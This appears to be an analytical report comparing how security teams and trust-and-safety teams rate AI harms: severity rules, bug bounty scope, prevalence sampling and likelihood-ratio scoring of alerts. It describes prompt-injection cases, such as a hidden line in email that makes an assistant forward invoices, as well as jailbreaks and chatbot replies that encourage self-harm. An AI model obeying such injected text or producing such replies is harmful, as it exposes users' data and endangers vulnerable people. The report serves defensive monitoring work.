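Qi and colleagues argue that breaking a model's guardrail is a security failure even if the resulting text is fairly harmless, because the guardrail is a critical part of the system. They are responding to critics of jailbreak research, who often say that a jailbroken model's bomb-making instructions are too naive and impractical to endanger anyone. They add that studying such failures prepares developers for models whose answers will be more dangerous. Later developments support their argument. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Anthropic delayed the public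 release of one model, Claude Mythos, because it performed so well at cyberattacks in internal tests. A jailbreak of a model like that could matter a great deal.

A jailbreak involves both a guardrail failure and the text the model then produces. The engineers who maintain the guardrail need to know the technique that got past it. The harm from the text depends on what it contains and who can use it. A single severity rating combines the two, so a clever technique that produces a swear word and a crude one that produces a working recipe for a nerve agent could both be rated "medium".

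Unsafe code raises a different problem. When a coding assistant writes the faulty customer lookup, no adversary is involved, and Lin and colleagues count software bugs among safety problems. A visitor who uses the flaw months later to take the customer table commits a security breach, though the code hasn't changed. The developer can prevent the loss only at the start, when classifying by intent gives him no reason to treat the flaw as a security matter.

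Intent explains fairly well why the two fields use different tools. But it is a poor rule for sorting alerts, because the analyst rarely knows the intent and the rule doesn't account for what happened to the victim.

### What harm taxonomies sort

A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of harm an AI system can cause. Qi and colleagues give two lists, one for problems researchers have traditionally treated as safety and one for security. Hateful and offensive output comes under "alignment" on the safety list, near entries on honesty and on users who trust a system too much. The security list follows the three properties that information security usually protects: confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (they can't tamper with it or with the system) and availability (the service keeps working).

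Prompt injection appears under integrity, confidentiality, and availability. It breaks integrity when it makes a model produce output that damages other software. In Amazon's assistant Q, an injection could break confidentiality by making the assistant write a link that sent the user's chat history to an attacker when the user clicked it. Injection breaks availability when it keeps a model busy with pointless tasks. Knowing only that an injection occurred therefore doesn't tell an analyst which kind of damage to look for.

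Three widely used taxonomies also separate the events, though in different ways. The *Generative AI Profile*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024, lists twelve risks. One entry covers dangerous, violent or hateful content, and another, on information security, covers prompt injection. NIST explains jailbreaking in the entry on content, whereas Lin and colleagues classify it under security.

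The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from many earlier frameworks, sorts them into seven domains. Exposure to toxic content falls under discrimination and toxicity, and attacks on AI systems fall under privacy and security. The repository uses a separate classification to record intent, whether a person or the AI caused the harm, and whether it happened before or after release. This handles jailbreaks better than a scheme that forces a choice between toxic and intentional, because an event can be recorded as both.

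Shelby and colleagues' 2023 taxonomy of sociotechnical harms classifies harms by their effect on people and has no categories for the techniques that cause them. A reply that demeans women is a representational harm, meaning one that degrades how society sees a group. The hidden line in the manager's mail would count as a privacy violation or an economic loss, depending on whom it hurt, and so would the faulty customer lookup once someone had exploited it.

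None of these lists provides a way to weigh one kind of harm against another. NIST's list includes both hateful content and information security, but it has no measure of how many hateful replies equal one stolen invoice. The number of entries doesn't measure importance either. Cisco's unified framework has 25 categories of harmful content and a single entry for code, but that doesn't mean content matters 25 times as much. Many products borrow a taxonomy's labels, but the points assigned to those labels have to come from another source.

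Taxonomies are still useful for routing and checking coverage. A company that compared its alert rules with NIST's twelve entries would quickly see which kinds of harm it wasn't monitoring. It could then assign a team to each before debating scores.

### Severity by consequence

Software vendors have long rated security flaws so that customers know which updates to install first. Some have now extended these ratings to AI, basing them mostly on the consequences of an attack rather than the technique used.

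Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops one level to "important". Microsoft also lists injections that only influence what the model writes, but gives them no severity rating and assesses content problems separately. Its security staff use the ratings as guidelines for sorting reports and consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

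The hidden line in the manager's mail would be rated critical if the assistant read new messages by itself. If the assistant acts only when she asks for a summary, it is debatable whether such an ordinary request counts as user interaction. In both cases, the rating depends on the invoices having been sent out. By contrast, Splunk's rule gives an allowed injection 80 points whether it exposed a thousand customers or made the assistant write in rhyme.

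Microsoft applies the same two ratings to a different technique, in which an attacker makes small changes to an input, such as an image, so that the model misreads it. This attack is also critical if it leaks another user's data without a click. A single technique can have several ratings. Stealing a model by copying its behaviour is critical if the model is confidential and low if it is public. Microsoft does not count revealing the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot as a vulnerability, although Prisma AIRS attacks systems to test whether they leak them.

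Red Hat, which sells open-source business software, uses almost the same test for its top two levels. It rates an easily exploited flaw critical if an attacker can expose, alter or delete other users' data without their involvement, and important if the attack needs their involvement. The moderate rating covers attacks that stop the model from responding, and the low rating covers certain ways of corrupting a model through further training. Red Hat does not change a rating when someone publishes a working attack. The rating therefore measures how bad a flaw is, but not whether anyone is exploiting it, which an analyst choosing her next case would also want to know.

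Red Hat classes harmful content as an AI safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Microsoft lists eleven categories of harmful content, from profanity to help with chemical and nuclear weapons, and marks each report as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". It considers how detailed the response was, how available the information already is and how the user was interacting with the model.

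### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its rules show which flaws a company wants to hear about first, and the payments quantify those priorities.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, announced a bounty for Google's AI products but directed reports about harmful content to the feedback button in each product, because the button records details that Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model, such as the model version and the user's context. A security engineer can often fix a vulnerability by changing one piece of software, but an abusive reply may come from tendencies throughout the model, so fixing it means working on the whole model over a longer period.

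SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. The exclusion seems to cover only attacks that have no further consequences. Google does pay when an attack changes a victim's account or leaks sensitive data, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* lists harmful actions caused by an injection among the cases Google rewards. Google would therefore pay nothing for an injection that only makes Gemini swear, but could pay thousands of dollars for one that makes it forward a victim's invoices.

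Rewards in Google's AI bug bounty depend on both the consequence of an attack and the product affected. Reporting a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Reporting a flaw that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in minor ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, multipliers for report quality can raise the total to $30,000.

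Google also pays for abuse and security issues from a unified set of tables, and SecurityWeek reports that one panel gives each report the highest reward available under either heading. This is a common scale that aggregates by taking the maximum. It works because Google first removed the content problems, and what remains mostly concerns accounts, data and access. However, the rewards don't measure harm, since they are lower for minor products even when a data leak exposes a person as much as one through Search would.

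OpenAI divides reports differently, and in March 2026 it opened a public safety bounty alongside its security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The safety bounty covers attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent, so the invoice theft would be a safety report at OpenAI and a security vulnerability at Microsoft. Reports of access to data or features beyond a user's permissions still go to the security bounty. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, and gives rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results it won't pay for. In 2023, TechTarget had already quoted OpenAI's explanation that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs".

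Anthropic's security bounty covers infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model, which have a separate email address for reports.

| Organisation | Injection that steals another user's data | Jailbreak that yields only rude text | Route for content reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical without user action, important with it | No severity; in or out of scope | Its security response centre, except for child abuse material |
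| Red Hat | Critical if easy and without user action, important with it | Not a vulnerability | None given in its rating guide |
| Google | Up to $15,000 before multipliers | No reward | Feedback button in the product |
| OpenAI | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | No reward | Private programmes for selected harms |
| Anthropic | Security bounty covers infrastructure and code | Outside the security bounty | Separate email address |

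All five treat rude text separately from data theft, and none gives it a severity score that could be added to the score for a break-in. This is decent evidence that separate treatment is workable, since these companies handle reports about some of the most widely used software. It is weaker evidence that separate treatment would work for monitoring, because a bounty team sorts reports of flaws that a vendor may take weeks to fix, while an analyst with a queue of live alerts has to decide within minutes which to open.

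### Content harms without a rating or an owner

The main objection to separate scales is that often only security gets one. Microsoft gives profanity and instructions for a biological weapon the same formal status in its list of content issues. Its staff presumably don't treat them alike, and Microsoft says this is the arrangement "at this stage". But someone who reports a chatbot that encourages suicide cannot tell from the published rules whether Microsoft will handle that report before or after one about swearing.

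It can also be unclear which team should handle a report. Google names the teams that receive its feedback, but OpenAI warns that its safety and security teams may pass reports to each other depending on scope and ownership. That is sensible, but a report can spend time in the wrong queue. A customer of these companies may have no safety team. If its security analysts adopt Red Hat's rule and decline harmful content, there may be no one to handle the toxic reply.

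*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the exclusions are too broad and that companies should pay for jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. It also objects to OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking work at least 50% of the time. The objection is sound for attacks that are easy to repeat. If a method works one time in ten, a stranger who sends the hidden line to a hundred managers will empty about ten inboxes. The post reports that OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, though it suggests the most likely explanation is that the systems are already fairly robust.

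A company that opened its bounty to all harmful content would probably also receive many invalid reports. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. That programme is separate from the AI bounty, but a reward for offensive chatbot replies would probably attract even more invalid reports, because such replies are much easier to produce than software flaws.

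Companies do pay for reports of some content failures, through narrower programmes. According to the same forum post, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions, and OpenAI pays up to $25,000 for a similar one. Both exceed Google's $20,000 base reward for hijacking a flagship account. Rewards at different companies are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that it is a mistake to rate everything in the content column "low", as Splunk's rule and most of AIShield's do.

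During 2026 several organisations began to build a scale specifically for jailbreaks. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, called on the US government to collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. A few days later Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others make a model much more dangerous, and that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe the difference. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives software flaws a standard score from 0 to 10.

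In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the rating as based on how much capability a jailbreak gives the user, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that gets a shop's chatbot to write a racist paragraph would score near the bottom, and a general method for extracting weapons advice would score near the top. Engineers could use the rating to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It would not help with a customer who asks about a refund and gets the same racist paragraph, because she did not use a jailbreak.

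A single attack can also end up on both lists. Suppose a shopping assistant reads a web page containing a hidden instruction, then sends a customer's home address to a stranger and tells her that she deserves to be hurt. Under Microsoft's rules, the leaked address makes the injection critical, while the threat is a content issue with no severity rating. The security team might block the page, close its case and never learn that the customer read the threat. Lin and colleagues recommend incident response that covers both fields, and a company with two queues could do this simply by giving both records the same case number. The security team would then close the leak while someone else contacted the customer, and neither would need to score the leak and the threat on the same scale.

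## The case from trust-and-safety work: ranking content harms by severity and reach

On a large platform, a trust-and-safety team would contact the customer who read the threat. These teams write the rules on what people may post, build software to detect violations and decide which cases reviewers see first. They also remove posts, disable accounts, hear appeals and estimate how much harmful content they missed. They have far more cases than their reviewers can handle, so they have spent years ranking different kinds of harmful content against each other.

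A security investigation usually has an end. In the case of the stolen invoices, analysts can trace the message with the hidden line, establish what left the company, have an engineer stop the assistant from sending mail without approval, and close the case. Abuse rarely ends that way, so trust-and-safety teams work mainly to reduce how often people encounter it. Schultz (2018), writing in *Hard Questions* as Facebook's head of data analytics, said that people will always try to post bad things and that the company can only try to control how often others see them. After a reviewer removes a slur, another user may type the same one a minute later. Chatbots have a similar problem, which is partly why Google sends reports of abusive replies to the teams that retrain its models. The difference isn't absolute, since security teams also face a steady stream of fraudulent emails that no patch will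 stop.

### Ordering the review queue

Facebook's reviewers used to work through reported posts roughly in the order they arrived. According to Meta, Facebook's parent company, reviewers spent most of their time on user-reported posts, and too much of it on mild or harmless ones. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the software that replaced this system, which puts the most critical posts first, whether a user or a detection system found them.

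Meta ranks posts for review by three main factors: severity (how likely the post is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it breaks the rules. Severity and likelihood resemble the impact and confidence in Splunk's formula, which has no equivalent of virality. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* gives posts about terrorism and suicide as examples of what reviewers should see first, along with rule-breaking posts that could reach a large audience.

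Schultz gives the reasoning behind such a ranking as a formula:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

The impact of each view is harder to measure than the number of views. Schultz says Facebook "can't numerically compare" the impact of terrorist propaganda with that of child sexual abuse images, but it still ranks them. A naked image breaks Facebook's rules, for example, but Facebook moves it up the queue if a man posted it to take revenge on a former girlfriend. Schultz compares this to triage in an emergency room, where a nurse can send in a patient with a heart attack before one with a broken wrist without calculating how much more urgent the heart attack is.

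This supports part of the case for one scale, because platforms already rank very different harms in one order, though Schultz admits that the order is partly subjective. AI developers do something similar. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes instructions for a model that grades another model's replies. The grader names the main category of harm, considers the harm's likelihood and severity, and assigns one level from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high). But neither Schultz's triage nor OpenAI's grader adds the levels of different harms together.

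A post can reach a million people, while a chatbot's reply usually has one reader. For chatbots, the closest equivalent to reach is the number of users who get the same kind of reply, for example after an update that makes the chatbot insult anyone who asks for a refund. Splunk's search counts such replies but leaves the count out of the score.

AI is also taking over much of the review work. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of all human review requests. For some types of content, Meta expects AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks by the end of 2026. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still write the policies, measure performance, make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts and inform the police when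 the law requires it. If software can read nearly everything, the ranking matters less for what gets read and more for which cases reach a person.

### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all views or interactions that contain a given kind of harmful content. To estimate it, Facebook draws a random sample of views and has people label the content in them. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one, so the estimate reflects what users saw. Facebook (2019) adds that prevalence, unlike a count of detections, includes content that nobody detected or reported.

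Suppose a shop's chatbot writes about a million replies a month. In March its filter blocks 500 abusive ones. Staff then read a random sample of 20,000 replies that customers received and find 40 abusive ones. Prevalence is 40 / 20,000, or 0.2%, so about 2,000 abusive replies got through. In April the shop installs a better filter, which blocks 2,000. A new sample of 20,000 contains 10 abusive replies, so prevalence is 0.05% and about 500 got through.

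| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive replies blocked | 500 | 2,000 |
| Abusive replies found in a sample of 20,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Estimated abusive replies that reached customers | 2,000 | 500 |

Customers saw a quarter as much abuse in April, but the number of flags quadrupled. A score that added 20 points per flag would rise from 10,000 to 40,000, and a manager watching it might conclude that the new filter had made things worse.

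Detection rates have a similar flaw. In Facebook's first published figures on hate speech, its systems had found only 23.6% of the removed content before users reported it. Facebook (2021) put the figure at over 97%. The company warned that this rate covers only the posts it caught, not those it missed.

Flags also include mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 puts enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91%, so roughly one action in eleven was wrong. The same report puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter, up from 0.15% to 0.16% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events.

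Prevalence estimates depend on accurate labels, though. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives the same reason for most of the increases in the previous quarter. A company that retrains its labellers should relabel some old samples before it compares prevalence across months.

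Sampling also works badly for rare harms. If the shop's chatbot encouraged self-harm in ten of its million replies, a random sample of 20,000 would miss all ten about four times in five. The company would need to search for such replies directly, or rely on users to report them.

On a large service, a rare problem can still affect many people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The figure measures potential, so it doesn't show how many people the chatbot actually misled. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried very little of the risk. If programmers began to use a chatbot more, overall prevalence could fall without making the chatbot any safer for people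 who ask it for personal advice. A team using prevalence to set priorities therefore needs separate figures for different kinds of use.

### What makes one harm worse than another

Platforms depend on judgement to assess severity, because prevalence doesn't measure it. In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied how people make these judgements. They interviewed 40 experts, mostly in content policy and moderation, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted 20 cards, with categories such as hate speech, spam and suicide promotion, from most to least severe and explained the order. Facebook partly funded the work.

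The researchers used the interviews to identify four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect how severe a harm is: whose perspective one takes, the intent behind the act, how much choice the victim had, the experience of the person judging the harm, the number of people involved, urgency, the victim's vulnerability, and whether the harm happens in public or private. Participants mostly agreed on how each dimension affected severity, except for the last. Some thought public harassment was worse because it drives people away from shared spaces, while others thought private blackmail was worse because the victim faces it alone.

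A chatbot might write "nobody would miss you" to an engineer who is testing it, or to a fourteen-year-old who has just said that she wants to die. Vulnerability and urgency are far higher in the second conversation. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that harm varies within a category, so a fixed score for each category will be wrong for many of the cases in it.

Participants' severity ratings did not depend on how common the content was. They rated child exploitation as far worse than spam, though spam is much more common. Nearly all put direct harm to children first. Industry experts on average rated content about self-injury and eating disorders as more severe than ordinary users did. Some participants reasoned that a person who reads such material still chooses whether to act on it. The comparison is rough because it included only 12 ordinary users, but it suggests that a product designer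 without experience of self-harm cases may set its severity level too low.

A companion survey, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), measured severity by questioning 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Each person saw a random 33 types and said how large a fine the poster should pay, how much Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately, and how upsetting the post was on a five-point scale. People could enter any number for the two money questions. The researchers capped extreme answers, rescaled each person's answers to a common range and averaged the two amounts.

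When they ranked the types from mildest to worst, severity rose exponentially in every country:

severity = A × e^(k × rank)

Here A is the starting level and k is the rate of growth. In the United States k was 0.029, so each step up the ranking raised severity by about 3%, and 24 steps roughly doubled it. The rate was lowest in India (0.015) and highest in Vietnam (0.031).

On the five-point scale, American participants rated child exploitation imagery 1.88 times as upsetting as clickbait, but by the money answers it was almost 15 times as severe. If a product added up scores from the five-point scale, two clickbait posts would outweigh one image of child exploitation. With the money answers, it would take 15. Jiang and colleagues argue that the five-point scale hides the true gap because nobody can answer above "extremely upsetting". That is plausible, but their own method may exaggerate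 the gap because it stretches every person's answers to fill the same range. Both methods rank child exploitation imagery as more severe, and that ranking is much more certain than either ratio.

Some of the 66 types were close to security threats, including spreading a virus, fraud and violations of privacy. Participants had no apparent difficulty rating these alongside hate speech and gore. Financial harm, the group that included fraud and privacy violations, had a typical rank of 15.5, compared with 28.5 for self-harm (1 is the most severe). These results are fairly good evidence that people can place content harms and security threats in a single ranking, and a reason not to assume that the public would always rank content harms as more severe.

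No two countries ranked the types of harmful content in the same order. They mostly agreed about the very worst and the mildest content, but for images of self-injury the highest and lowest national ranks were 45 places apart. Each type got only about 100 ratings per country, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement in the middle of the ranking. Even so, a vendor that uses one set of points for customers worldwide is choosing either one country's view or an average that matches no country's view.

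### Severity ratings for chatbot conversations

Researchers have recently tried to rate chatbot replies as platforms rate posts, especially in conversations about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The psychiatrists' agreement was still poor, between 0.09 and 0.30 on the eight scales and 0.19 for severity of potential harm, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum.

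Suicide and self-harm were among the subjects the psychiatrists disagreed on most. In interviews, they described different ideas of a good reply. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never ask for help again. The third wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. The researchers conclude that an average of such ratings may match no expert's judgement. In absolute terms, the gaps were smaller than the agreement scores suggest. Ratings of replies about suicidal thoughts differed from their average by about 0.6 points, but a gap of that size can still move a reply from "medium" to "high".

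Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, got much better agreement by asking about behaviour. Clinicians read 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, and checked whether the chatbot did specific things, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts or giving details of a crisis service. The rating on each of five dimensions was the worst that any single behaviour earned, so a friendly tone could not cancel out a missed warning. Agreement between clinicians was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model using the same form reached 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus.

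Spring Health, the company behind the test, employs both the researchers and the clinicians, and colleagues with the same training may agree more than strangers would. The test also measures something different from Jafari and colleagues' scales. Still, "did it give a crisis number?" is easier to answer than "how harmful was this, from 1 to 5?", and an engineer can tell from the answer what to fix.

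Automatic severity ratings need similar checks. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rated 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts judged whether each one was harmful. The model caught over 90% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful, but its chance-corrected agreement with them was only fair (0.33 to 0.39). The comparison treated every rating of 2 or more as harmful, so it didn't test whether dialogues rated 5 were worse than those rated 3.

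Raters may rank harms in the same order but score them at different levels. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts that might lead a model to harm disabled people. One rater's typical score was 2 and another's was 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. A review queue can use such ratings, because a reviewer needs only the order. But if an alert were set to fire at 3, whether it fired would depend heavily on who did the rating.

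In a chatbot conversation, both the user's prompt and the model's reply can contain harmful text. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rates 1,250 prompts and their replies separately, from 0 to 3, for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Comparing the highest rating on each side shows whether the reply was more harmful than the prompt. A message from someone who wants to die may rate high, but a good reply to it rates 0. A security analyst would normally treat a flagged prompt as possible misbehaviour by the user, but this user needs help.

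### Specialist queues and urgent routes

Ranking is only part of how platforms handle severe content. Meta's software also sends each post to reviewers who know the subject and the language. A reviewer who can recognise terrorist propaganda in Arabic may be unable to judge a post about eating disorders in Portuguese, so a single list shared by all reviewers would waste both specialists' time.

A policy expert told Scheuerman and colleagues that her company had to detect child abuse material, respond to it very quickly, and coordinate with outside partners. Another participant explained that a user who commits minor violations gets a warning or a strike, while a single case of child grooming should be enough to disable the account. Security teams also let minor events accumulate and act at once on the worst, for example by setting a ransomware detection to alert directly. The disagreement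 is about which events deserve immediate action.

Schultz's formula shows why urgent routes have to bypass any total. Suppose a team assigns a harm of 1 per view to a swear word and 1,000 per view to a message urging a teenager to kill himself. A clip of someone swearing with 10,000 views then has a total impact of 10,000, while the message, which only the teenager has read, has 1,000, so the clip ranks first. The team could raise the message's harm per view, but a clip with enough views would outrank it at any fixed value. With an urgent route, a person sees the message straight away, however many views the clip has.

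Even an urgent route can receive a large number of reports. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, or about 28,000 a day. More than 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children, including cases where a child seemed to be in imminent danger. Someone has to find those cases among the rest, so reports within an urgent route also need to be ranked.

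Part 3 of Britain's Online Safety Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, also requires companies to assess the risk of users encountering priority illegal content, "with each kind separately assessed". *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, groups more than 130 offences into 18 kinds, including terrorism, hate, fraud, and encouraging suicide or serious self-harm. A company must judge the likelihood and impact of each kind and rate its risk as negligible, low, medium or high.

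A company may use its own method, but Ofcom expects a separate, justified conclusion for each of the 18 kinds of illegal content, because the ratings determine which safety measures apply. Ofcom's guidance has a general table of risk levels and dedicated tables for grooming, images of child abuse and links to such images. All 18 kinds share the same four levels, so managers can compare them, but a low risk of fraud cannot offset a high risk of grooming. An inadequate assessment can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The duty covers search engines and services where users can encounter one another's content, so a shop's own chatbot may fall outside it, but the shop could still use the same method.

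### "Toxicity" as a single category

Splunk's search and AIShield's toxicity rule, both built for security, each give harmful content a single low rating, so a chatbot that swears at a customer can get the same score as one that encourages her to kill herself. Most trust-and-safety teams would put these near opposite ends of the review queue, and would probably want a person to see the second immediately.

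A low score for both is reasonable if security analysts use the list only to look for intruders, but not if the company treats it as its record of AI risk and nobody else is watching for harmful content.

Giving all toxic output a high score would fill the queue with alerts about swearing. A better scale would at least separate profanity, hate, threats and encouragement of self-harm. Cisco's content guardrails have separate names, so Splunk could score them differently without new detection.

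Dividing the category would not catch everything, because dangerous replies don't always contain offensive language. Bentley and colleagues' most serious rating covers a chatbot that misses a user's hints about suicide, or that encourages her to rely on it instead of on other people. It could do both in warm, polite sentences that a filter for abusive language would not flag.

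## Do the points measure the same thing?

Separate scores for profanity, threats and encouragement of self-harm would help, but someone would still have to decide what a point stands for. A trust-and-safety reviewer who gives a message 90 points usually means it would do great harm, while a security analyst who gives a strange login 30 points means it might be a sign of an attack. Each number makes sense to the person using it, but it is far from clear what their sum would mean.

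### Harm, likelihood and evidence

A risk score can represent at least three quantities that vary independently: how bad the harm is or would be, how likely it is, and how strongly the event suggests an attack.

| Event | How bad the harm is | How likely it is | Evidence of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot insults a customer who asked about a refund | Moderate | Certain, since she has read it | None |
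| A guardrail blocks the hidden line in the manager's mail | Severe if the line had worked | Almost nil for this message | Strong |
| A coding assistant writes the faulty customer lookup | Severe if a visitor exploits it | Uncertain | None |
| Someone coaxes a racist paragraph out of the chatbot for fun | Slight | Certain | Strong |

The events also call for different first steps, such as apologizing to the customer or repairing the function. If each event were scored 50, no one could tell from the score which step to take.

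Software security already separates some of these quantities. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the basic CVSS score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, has separate ratings for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner. Splunk's formula instead multiplies impact by confidence, so an analyst who sees only the result cannot recover either.

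### When evidence adds up

Adding points is sound when every alert is independent evidence about one hypothesis, such as "this application is under attack". An alert's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the alert if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability if it is false. An alert that fires in 10% of the hours when an application is under attack and in 1% of other hours has a likelihood ratio of 10.

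Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines the alerts by multiplication:

odds after the alerts = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

To illustrate the security teams' argument, suppose an application is under attack in one hour out of 1,000. The odds before any alert are 1 to 999. Three alerts then arrive in the same hour, with likelihood ratios of 10, 5 and 4. Their product is 200, so the odds become 200 to 999, and the probability of an attack is 200 / 1,199, or about 17%. The strongest alert alone would have raised the probability to only about 1%.

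Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + log(ratio 3)

If a team awards 10 points for each factor of ten in the likelihood ratio, the three alerts earn 10, 7 and 6 points. The application starts the hour at −30, because attacks are rare, and the alerts raise it to −7. A threshold on a running total, as in risk-based alerting, therefore works well if the points are logarithms of likelihood ratios. In this example, alerts totaling 30 points would bring the score to zero, where an attack is about as likely as not. A team could reasonably investigate well before that, because an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than a break-in.

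The independence condition is easy to break. Suppose one guardrail checks the manager's mail for injections, a second for invisible text and a third for suspicious requests to send mail, and all three fire on the same hidden line. If the second and third always fire when the first does, they add no information. A product that adds the points for all three will then use a ratio of 200 instead of the correct 10, and put the probability of an attack at 17% instead of 1%.

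Now suppose the application produces ten toxic replies, and such replies are equally likely whether or not anyone is attacking it. Each reply has a ratio of 1, and the product of the ten ratios is also 1, so the probability of an attack stays at 0.1%. Each reply should score zero points, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Even if the chatbot had urged ten customers to kill themselves, the probability of an attack would still be 0.1%. Someone should act on those replies at once because the customers are in danger, but a total that estimates the chance of an intrusion does not measure that danger. If Splunk's rule gives each toxic row 20 or 50 points, it either treats the reply as evidence of an attack, which it may not be, or adds a measure of harm to a measure of evidence.

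### Toxic replies as evidence

Sometimes a toxic reply has a ratio well above 1. Suppose a guardrail flags a jailbreak attempt but lets it through, and an analyst wants to know whether it worked. One attempt in five succeeds, so the odds of success are 1 to 4. A toxic reply follows 60% of successful attempts and 2% of failed ones, so its ratio is 30. A toxic reply directly after the attempt therefore raises the odds to 30 to 4, and the probability that the jailbreak worked is about 88%.

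An abusive reply from a model may be evidence of an attack when the user coaxed it out, but the same reply to a customer who asked about a refund may show only that the model was badly trained. The strength of the evidence depends on the context, so a fixed score for "toxicity" cannot be right in both conversations. The reply can also do more harm where it is weaker evidence of an attack, since the abuse hurts the customer far more than the person who coaxed it out.

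A likelihood ratio also depends on the hypothesis being tested. An abusive reply may be strong evidence that a particular user has got past the filter, but almost no evidence that a stranger is stealing invoices through the email assistant. To add content alerts and security alerts into one "AI risk" score, an analyst would first need a hypothesis that both are evidence for or against, and "something is wrong with this application" is too vague to give a likelihood ratio.

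Estimating these ratios requires records of past attacks, which many companies lack for AI systems. The team would have to guess the ratios at first and correct them using closed cases, as it can with the confidence values in risk-based alerting.

### When losses add up

Points can also be added if they stand for expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 5% chance of losing £40,000 is an expected loss of £2,000, and a 50% chance of losing £1,000 is an expected loss of £500, for a total of £2,500. This sum is valid whether or not the two events are independent, but it requires the team to measure all losses in the same unit and count each loss only once.

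Splunk's impact × confidence looks much like an expected loss, but adding it over several alerts breaks the second condition. Suppose an intrusion would have an impact of 80, and five alerts each point to it with a confidence of 30. Each alert scores 24, so they add up to 120, but the expected loss can't exceed 80 even if the intrusion is certain. To get an expected loss, the team should combine the five alerts into one probability and multiply that by 80.

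Adding points works better for harms that have already happened to different people. The harms from insulting a hundred customers add up, so a cap on repeated alerts would understate the total, even though such a cap is suitable when alerts are treated as evidence.

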